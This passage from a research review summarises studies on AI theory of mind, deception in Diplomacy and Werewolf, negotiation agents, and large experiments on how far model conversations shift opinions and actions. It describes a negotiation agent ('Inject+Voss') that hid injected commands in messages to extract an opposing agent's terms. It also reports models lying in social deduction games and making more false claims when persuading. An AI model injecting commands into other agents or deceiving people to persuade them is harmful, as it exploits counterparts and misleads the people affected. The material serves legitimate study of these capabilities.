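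*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Sally story in which the model has to make Sally believe something, rather than predict where she will look. The model does this by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To give her a false belief about the marble, it might let her see the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move the marble to the box. Harder versions involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

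GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. Its performance varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than the participants' did. All the models and the participants were better at creating true beliefs than false ones.

The researchers also turned each task into a set of ordinary questions about a finished story, which makes it possible to compare answering with acting. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

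| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Ranking these models by the first column alone would put them in exactly the wrong order. GPT-5's mistakes on the questions also did little to predict where it would fail in practice. It acted successfully in 73% of the tasks whose questions it got wrong, compared with 82% of those whose questions it got right.

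This is progress on planning to change beliefs. But Slater and colleagues told the models exactly which beliefs to create, and the characters went wherever the models sent them, with no wishes of their own for the models to discover. In that respect, the task is more like the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 already did well.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can allow for what someone else doesn't know. Two copies of a model each play a character and have to choose the same word without communicating. One is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows who the other is, the natural choice is "stitches", which fits both jobs. If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of sewing. If neither knows, the best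 choice is "bicycle", which is unrelated to either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost perfect in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, scored only about 20% to 30% in the second, usually because the tailor didn't account for what the surgeon didn't know. In the third, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. This was a small pilot with ten sets of words, and no people took the test, so it isn't clear that a real tailor and surgeon would both choose "bicycle".

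The result closest to o3's failure comes from another part of Ackerman's game, in which the model itself has to name the object and should ask its teammate if it may have missed a change while it was out of the room. Without reasoning, no model did much better than chance at recognizing that it needed to ask, but with reasoning, several recent models did as well as the human players. The human players were ten people recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, so they were probably sharper than average.

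Recent models can therefore work out that they are missing information and ask for it. But the rules of that game list asking as one of three possible moves, which a real conversation doesn't do. The version of MindGames in which o1-preview did so well gave similar help. Later models would probably beat o3's 6% in the hidden condition, but these tests can't show by how much.

A persuader could also get more out of current models by showing them an example of a good conversation, as the 2025 experiment did, or by giving them a profile of the listener. In the first experiment, telling o3 what was in the target's mind turned it from a much worse persuader than people into a much better one. But everything o3 was told was true, whereas a profile built from survey answers or social media posts will contain mistakes.

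The people in MindGames also had little reason to hide what they wanted. In games such as Diplomacy and Werewolf, they often do.

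## Testing models against other players in negotiation and bluffing games

Players of Diplomacy and Werewolf have good reason to hide their plans, so these games test a model's understanding of people harder than a conversation with someone who answers every question honestly. Misjudging an opponent may hurt a player several turns later, and the game ends with a clear score. But the score depends on much besides understanding the opponents. A strong chess player can beat a weak one without any idea what their opponent is thinking, and a model might likewise win a negotiation through calculation, fluent talk or tactics memorized from the internet.

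### How Cicero played Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power just before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centers. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. Players often need support from each other's armies, but promises are not binding.

Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play this game at a human level. Its language model was small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and had trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in December 2022, describe how it worked:

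1. Cicero predicted each player's move from the board and from its own conversation with that player.
2. It chose the move that would do best against those predictions.
3. It passed the language model an *intent*, which consisted of its own planned move and the move it wanted from the other player. The language model wrote a message to fit. The requested move had to be one that the other player was likely to make or would benefit from.
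4. It ran the message through filters, which removed most nonsense, many contradictions of the plan, and messages that would hurt its position, for instance by revealing an attack to the victim.

Cicero updated its intents every time it sent or received a message.

The prediction in the first step combined habit with self-interest. Let τ(a) be the probability that a human player would make move a in that position after that conversation, and let Q(a) be what the move is worth to the player. Then

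predicted probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp[Q(a)/λ]

A large λ keeps the prediction close to what people usually do, and a small λ shifts it toward what would benefit the player. Suppose England promises to withdraw, and people who write such messages withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20%. If attacking is worth one unit more to England, the predicted chance of an attack is 40% when λ is 1 and 65% when λ is 0.5. The full method repeats this calculation while also adjusting the other players' predicted moves. Cicero therefore relied less on a promise when breaking it would benefit the sender, and it never had to decide whether the message was a lie.

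Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players didn't know that one of their opponents was a machine. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

Cicero's model of those opponents was narrow, though. Everyone in Diplomacy wants more territory, so Cicero, unlike a persuader in MindGames, never had to find out what a player valued. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that it did not account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and that it had little control over when to ask a question or reveal information.

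### Whether Cicero won by talking

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centers than people did when playing the same power, with a large gap for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and a small one for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

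To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that hadn't been in their plan. People and Cicero both attempted this in about 8% of their messages. People's attempts on other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's.

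Some of that difference may come from distrust of machines. These players knew that Cicero was in the game, and they became fairly good at identifying it. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero broke its promises about half as often as people did, according to the researchers' rough automatic measure. Players also lied to Cicero more often, in 3.7% of their messages to it, compared with 0.6% of their messages to other people.

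Before the games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Some of the talking copies used full English, some could discuss only moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message added just 0.2 supply centers compared with random ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The researchers conclude that Cicero won through strategy. That seems right, but this test may understate the value of talking to people, because copies of the same program can predict each other fairly well without messages.

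Winning through strategy still required a model of how people play. Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier built a program that learned a version of Diplomacy without dialogue by playing against itself. It was superhuman in two-player games but did poorly against several people, because its moves didn't fit what human allies expected. Cicero avoided this by basing its predictions on human play. So predicting what people would do seems to have mattered a lot in Diplomacy, much more than persuading them to do something else.

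### Telling lies and catching them

In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are. They kill a villager each night, and by day everyone argues and votes to remove a suspect. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. Language models have played games like this since at least 2023. In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) found that the more advanced of two GPT models did better as the killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it argued better and not because it moved differently.

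More recently, Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to their public rankings of models. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, since superseded, held the top places in early 2026. But we can't tell from a ranking based on game results whether a model is good at lying, spotting lies, or both.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scores deceiving and detecting deception separately. After each public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players rate how deceptive it seemed. Each listener also keeps a running suspicion score for every player, which weights the latest rating at 70% and the previous score at 30%. If a villager's suspicion of a player is 0.2 and the villager rates that player's next statement 0.9, the score rises to 0.69.

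The method is more useful than the results, which are inconsistent. The abstract gives the number of statements as 7,320, but the results section gives it as 324. In the results section, speakers labeled 69% of their own statements deceptive, so a listener who called every statement deceptive would be right 69% of the time, and the reported precision of 71% to 73% is barely better. Villagers also suspected the werewolves slightly less than the seer, a player on the villagers' side who can secretly check people's roles.

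An accusation can also make observers suspect the accuser, so *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures what they believe about both the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation. This comes closer to testing persuasion than a win rate does, because it records whose mind changed and in which direction.

There is some evidence that models lie at least as well as people do. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4o play 35 games of Mafia against copies of itself and compared those games with 28 played by people. GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and tried to name the two mafia members. It got at least one right 52.3% of the time for GPT-4o's games and 58.6% for the human games. Random guessing would have scored 38% and 40% respectively. With so few games, the difference could easily be chance. The transcripts were also very different,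 since GPT-4o averaged 110 words per message and people averaged six. The study didn't test whether people could identify the mafia members in GPT-4o's games.

Two studies of Among Us, a similar game set on a spaceship, found different patterns of deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a text version, in which impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers, and the mix of tactics didn't predict who won. *Lies We Can See* (2026) tested 12 models that could also see and move around. Vagueness made up only 0.6% of the behavior it recorded, while outright falsehoods made up 37%, perhaps because impostors that can pretend to do a task have less need to deflect suspicion by talking.

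In the second study, models that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. An earlier comparison of only two models had found one better as impostor and the other better as crewmate. If the larger study is right, a model's win rate in such games may mostly reflect its general capability.

### What a correct guess is worth in a negotiation

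Bluffing games reward players for working out who is on which side. In a negotiation, the useful hidden information is usually what the other side cares about most.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant have to agree on the length of a lease and the move-in date. The landlord gets 80 points for the lease length they want and 20 for the date they want, while the tenant gets 20 for the lease length and 80 for the date. If they settle an issue halfway, each side gets half its points for that issue. They can also change the rent, which moves points from one side to the other.

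| What the landlord does | Landlord | Tenant | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the tenant has the same priorities and splits both issues halfway | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Guesses right, gives up the date and asks for nothing | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Guesses right and trades the date for the lease | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Makes the same trade and also gets 20 points of extra rent | 100 | 60 | 160 |

Negotiators call the trade in the third row *log-rolling*. A correct guess raises the joint value from 100 to 160 and, with the extra rent, doubles the landlord's score. The tenant still does better than under the even split, so they have reason to accept. In the second row, the landlord guesses just as well but ends up worse off than before.

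In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated car sales with ten terms, such as price, warranty and color. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of what the informed agents wrote about those priorities in their reasoning was correct.

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted did not help the seller. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is ideal, the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, while the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there was certainly no gain, and the share of negotiations that broke down rose from 13% to 22%. Informed buyers gained almost nothing either. Sellers tended to move toward what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything in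 return.

The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Having the agents write down before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't make the deals more efficient. Other models and setups may do better, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results in this field can change with both.

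### What won the MIT-led tournament

The largest negotiation tournament used the same model throughout and varied its instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The resulting agents played each other in about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

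Warmth was one of the best predictors of success. Agents whose prompts emphasized friendliness and empathy reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But they earned fewer points in negotiations that ended in a deal, so warmth seems to have helped by preventing breakdowns. Agents with more dominant prompts got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less joint value. GPT-4.5 rated the prompts for both traits, but the traits weren't randomly assigned, so other features of the prompts might explain these results.

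The agent that claimed the most value for itself, using a prompt called "Inject+Voss", cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal what it might offer, then pressing for those terms. This gave it excellent information about its opponents without any skill at reading them, and the method wouldn't work on a person. The other agents' ratings of how the negotiation had felt put it in the bottom 4%, which kept it from winning the overall prize.

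The overall winner prompted its agent to prepare in writing before negotiating, including by assessing what the other side might want. The agent reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own. These results give some support to the idea that modeling the other side helps, but the prompt also covered goals, prices, tactics and protection against prompts like Inject+Voss, any of which could explain the agent's success.

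### Separating a win from a good model of the opponent

Researchers can find out why a model wins by scoring its beliefs about its opponent separately from its results. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each negotiate a price 1,800 times with a simulated opponent. They knew the opponent's price limit, urgency and attitude, and had each model estimate them during the negotiation. They also measured how much of the available gain the model captured. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept as little as 60, a buyer who pays 70 captures 30 of the available 40, or 75%.

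| Model | Error in beliefs about the opponent | Share of the gain captured |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.212 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.222 | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.251 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.271 | 64% |

Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but only a middling result. GPT-4o-mini had more accurate beliefs than Gemini 3.1 Pro but captured less than a third as large a share. Across all 13 models, the correlation between belief error and share captured was about −0.3. With so few models, this is weak evidence that more accurate beliefs go with better results.

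Zhang and colleagues then corrected some models' beliefs. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities a perfect reasoner would have assigned closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy. Telling it the truth about the opponent closed the whole gap. For Grok 4.20, the same two corrections closed 18% and 100% of the gap, while GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either.

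The stronger models could therefore use a fact about an opponent but not a well-founded guess. This fits o3's results in MindGames, where it did much better when it was given the bot's beliefs and wants. The limitation is a problem for real persuaders, who mostly have guesses. It is also consistent with the car sales results, because a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay can simply hold out for a price just below it, while a list of priorities is useful only to someone who can work out a trade from it.

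The game Avalon tests whether players can work out what someone else knows. One player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are but has to hide this, because the evil side can still win by naming Merlin after the good side completes its missions. The results of 60 games between language models in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) imply that the evil side made 25 such guesses and got five right. Random guesses among the good players would have got about six right. In the games between people recorded for *InMind* (2025), the evil side found Merlin in 41% of 22 attempts, although those games may have had a different number of players. In the games between models, the evil side still won most of the 60, nearly always without having to find Merlin.

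Another test is to take the beliefs away and see whether the model still wins. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, did this with a DeepSeek model playing Werewolf. A separate program tracked how likely each player was to hold each role and updated the probability p after every claim, vote or death:

logit(new p) = logit(old p) + weight × direction × credibility, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

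Suppose a villager thinks there is a 30% chance that Ada is a werewolf, and Ben accuses her. With a weight of 1, the probability rises to 49% if Ben's credibility is 0.8 but only to 34% if it is 0.2.

The villagers' side won 39.0% of 200 games when the players could see these probabilities, compared with 20.5% when the researchers removed them. Gao and colleagues rightly treat the cause of this difference as unresolved. Better tracking of beliefs may not explain it, because players' choices matched the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. The villagers' side also won more often when only the werewolves saw the probabilities (31.3%) than when only the villagers' side did (25.3%). That gap could be chance, but better detection by the villagers should have produced the opposite pattern. The version without probabilities also kept the rest of a prompt designed around them, which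 may have handicapped it.

A better control would be to give players the same kind of list with the names shuffled. If they won just as often, the content of the beliefs couldn't be what helped them.

Neither test shows whether a model that understands other models also understands people. Vaccaro and colleagues began to check this by having 259 people negotiate with the tournament's agents, for a total of 1,550 negotiations. People's ratings of how a negotiation felt correlated at 0.54 with the ratings that AI opponents gave. Other models are therefore a fair guide to whether an agent is pleasant to deal with, but the researchers were still collecting the data needed to rank the agents by how well they do against people.

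## Measuring how far a model's conversation moves people

Unlike MindGames, the largest persuasion experiments have a control group. They leave little doubt that a chat with a language model can change people's opinions, and a 2026 study found that models were better at changing them than elite debaters. The models seem to have won mostly by giving people a lot of information very quickly, which requires little knowledge of the listener, though the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears.

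### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments have a randomly assigned control group and measure people's opinions twice. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the city should build the tram line", from 0 to 100. Those in the persuasion group then talk with a model prompted to argue for a particular position. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

Suppose both groups start at 50 on average, and the persuasive group ends at 61 and the control group at 52. The persuasive effect is 9 points rather than 11, because answers rose by 2 points even without persuasion. Researchers usually estimate it with a regression:

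final opinion = a + b × initial opinion + τ × treated + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the rest, and τ is the persuasive effect. Random assignment makes the comparison fair even without the initial opinion, but including it removes a lot of noise. If initial and final opinions have a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the original, which improves precision about as much as having five times as many participants.

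Many experiments use an *active control*, in which the control group also chats with a model, but about something neutral. The difference between the groups then can't come just from spending ten minutes talking to an AI. It can still come from politeness, since people can usually tell what the persuader wants and may give the answer they think is expected. Researchers can partly address this by asking again months later, or by measuring whether participants will make a small sacrifice, such as giving up money.

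### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, who talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier.

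A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the *Science* experiments were much larger and so better able to detect a difference of this size.

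Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. However, this relationship was not reliable among the finished models that companies had released. *Post-training*, which shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text, seems to have mattered more for those models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were thought to be the same size. That difference is about what the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

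Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models to persuade. They built a *reward model*, which predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for two open models from Meta and by about 0.6 for commercial models. In the study's July 2025 preprint, the smaller Meta model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training on 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference.

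A reward model of this kind is a narrow model of people, so its success is some evidence that predicting listeners' reactions helps a persuader. But the replies it selected also contained more factual claims, which may be why they were persuasive.

The study's comparison of prompts suggests that persuasion depended little on understanding the listener. A prompt that told the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for one that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to draw out the person's views before arguing (*deep canvassing*) or appeal to the person's own moral values (*moral reframing*) did worse than that basic prompt. Both strategies depend more than most on reading the listener well, but they may work better for a human persuader, since the experiment tested only how well models carried them out. Giving the model information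 about the participant added less than half a point.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

Opinions of presidential candidates seem harder to move than opinions about policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The effects were around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*,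 which discuss an earlier draft. These effects are small, but larger than the usual effect of a campaign video. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that a model was most effective with people who opposed the candidate it argued for, and that factual arguments worked better than talk about personality.

It's unclear how many votes such a shift would change. As one referee pointed out, someone who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more guarded than if it had hidden its purpose.

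### Models against expert persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured the gap with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers, and found 0.02 in favor of the models (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes an older meta-analysis of 121 experiments that also found no difference in effects on attitudes or behavior.

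The average of 0.02 covers a lot of variation, though. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Their result was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, but it provides little evidence about conversations with newer models.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested those. They first released the paper in June and have since updated it. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and in the opinion experiments all of them used the information prompt. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. These are the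 effects on opinions about policy, compared with a neutral chat:

| Persuader | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 selected online workers | Among the best in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
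| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, practicing with the AI and studying its replies | 9.7 |
| AI models | Information prompt | About 12.9 |

The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and could win up to £1,000. The gap was 6.0 points when the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI average.

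The contest favored the language models. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and they were talking to strangers, who might have trusted a friend or a doctor more. They might also do better face to face. Still, a persuader would most likely use a language model in text, and the debaters had prepared far more thoroughly than most canvassers do.

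A coaching tool showed the debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

Making the AI's messages shorter and slower made much more difference. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues had it write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each message, roughly matching the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

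### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

The researchers attribute this to the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, which was about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed AI. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In a separate analysis of individual conversations, adjusting for claims shrank the gap between unrestricted AI and people to about one point, which could be due to chance. The *Science* study had already found a similar pattern, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

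If this is right, a persuader who makes many points may not need to understand the listener as well. Someone who can make only three points has to guess which ones the listener will care about, while someone who makes 37 can cover most of the likely concerns. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why claims persuade people. Another is that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

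The 89% figure describes variation among 13 averages, which makes it less impressive than it sounds. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations, so a factor can explain nearly all the variation between conditions but very little of why one person changed their mind and another didn't. The conditions also differed in much more than the number of claims. The human part of the pattern comes from four groups, and the groups that made more claims may also have argued better. In the *Science* study, the researchers assigned prompts at random, which is a better test, but a prompt changes the whole conversation, not just the number of facts in it. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

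The speed limit doesn't isolate the effect of claims either, because it changed the length of messages, the delay between them and the number of claims at once. A slower conversation gives people more time to think of objections, which could reduce persuasion even if they heard just as many claims. Participants' ratings give some support to the explanation that the slow AI persuaded less because it made fewer claims. When the AI was slow, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by 6 or 7.

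The coached debaters are harder to fit into this account. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 claims and was no more persuasive than they were. Going from 37 claims to 12 had reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If the effect depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, a persuader making 4.6 should have been about 3.5 points less persuasive than the slowed AI. The debaters must have made up the difference somehow. They may have chosen their claims better, which could have depended on understanding the listener, or they may have been better at something unrelated to facts.

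Claim density is probably a large part of the models' advantage, but no one has shown that it is the cause. A cleaner experiment would hold message length and speed constant and vary only the number of claims.

### Persuasion and factual accuracy

A model that makes many claims may also make many false ones. In the *Science* study, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the information prompt increased the number of claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

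The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Training on successful conversations provides better evidence, because it made claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models any less persuasive. So the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may be avoidable. Errors may be more common when a model has to produce more facts.

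In the study of expert persuaders, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so persuaders have little reason to be careful. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

Errors can also be more common on one side. In the American election experiment, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for Trump than for Harris, although Lin and colleagues had instructed them to be truthful.

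### From opinions to actions

What people say on a survey can differ from what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 try to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Anyone who agreed to sign had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

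The information prompt was the best at changing opinions but had no advantage in getting people to sign petitions. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but raised signing by about 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second, it raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of eight strategies. A prompt that let the model combine all the other strategies, including getting people to plan when and how they would act, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

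Hackenburg and colleagues also report that effects on support and on signing were uncorrelated across 15 conditions (r = 0.05). With so few conditions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this result alone is weak evidence. The results for the information prompt are more convincing because they compare large groups directly and appeared in both experiments.

One likely reason for the difference is that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who did. A persuader who wants signatures should therefore look for people who already agree but haven't signed. That requires predicting people's current opinions, which is easier than predicting whose mind an argument would change.

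Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the last experiment in the study of expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to raise donations for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The AI was prompted to explain concretely what a donation achieves. It raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. So information can lead people to act when it is about what the action will accomplish. But the stakes were very low, and people may be more willing to give away a pound they have just received than their own savings.

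### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. A month after participants in the *Science* study talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Among the American voters, about a third remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave its participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

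Politeness can't easily explain the part of the effect that lasted for months. The 11 points that faded could have been a real but temporary change of mind, or they could partly reflect a wish to give the expected answer, and the follow-up can't show which.

Changes in belief about conspiracy theories may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Someone who has learned why a specific piece of evidence is wrong may have less reason to change back than someone who has come to like a tax policy slightly more and keeps hearing arguments against it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues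 with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human. Later work by Costello and others found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

Because the effect decays, a conversation in the last week before a vote could be worth several times as much to a political campaign as the same conversation in the spring. The campaign could instead keep talking to the same people, but researchers haven't yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

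## Comparing with psychographic targeting run by people

Campaigns tailored messages to individuals long before language models could hold a conversation. *Microtargeting* means sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on data about them. It is *psychographic* when it relies on inferred personality, values or motives instead of demographics alone. This earlier work sets a low benchmark for how much a persuader gains from knowing the audience. Researchers could predict personality only roughly, matching advertisements to it brought tiny gains in absolute terms, and political advertisements seem to affect most kinds of people about equally.

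The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect digital traces, such as Facebook Likes, from volunteers who also fill in a personality questionnaire.
2. Build a statistical model that predicts a trait from the traces, and apply it to people who never took the questionnaire.
3. Write a message for each kind of person, such as a lively one for extraverts and a quiet one for introverts.
4. Pay a platform to show each message to the people it was written for.

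### Predicting personality from Likes

The best-known evidence on the first two steps comes from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They used data from 58,466 American volunteers, who had an average of 170 Likes each. They compressed a table of who had liked what into 100 underlying dimensions, then predicted each person's traits from those dimensions using regressions.

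The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and at most 0.30 for the other three Big Five traits. By the formula used earlier for digital twins, predictions with a correlation of 0.40 rank two people in the right order about 63% of the time. Facts about people were easier to predict. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time.

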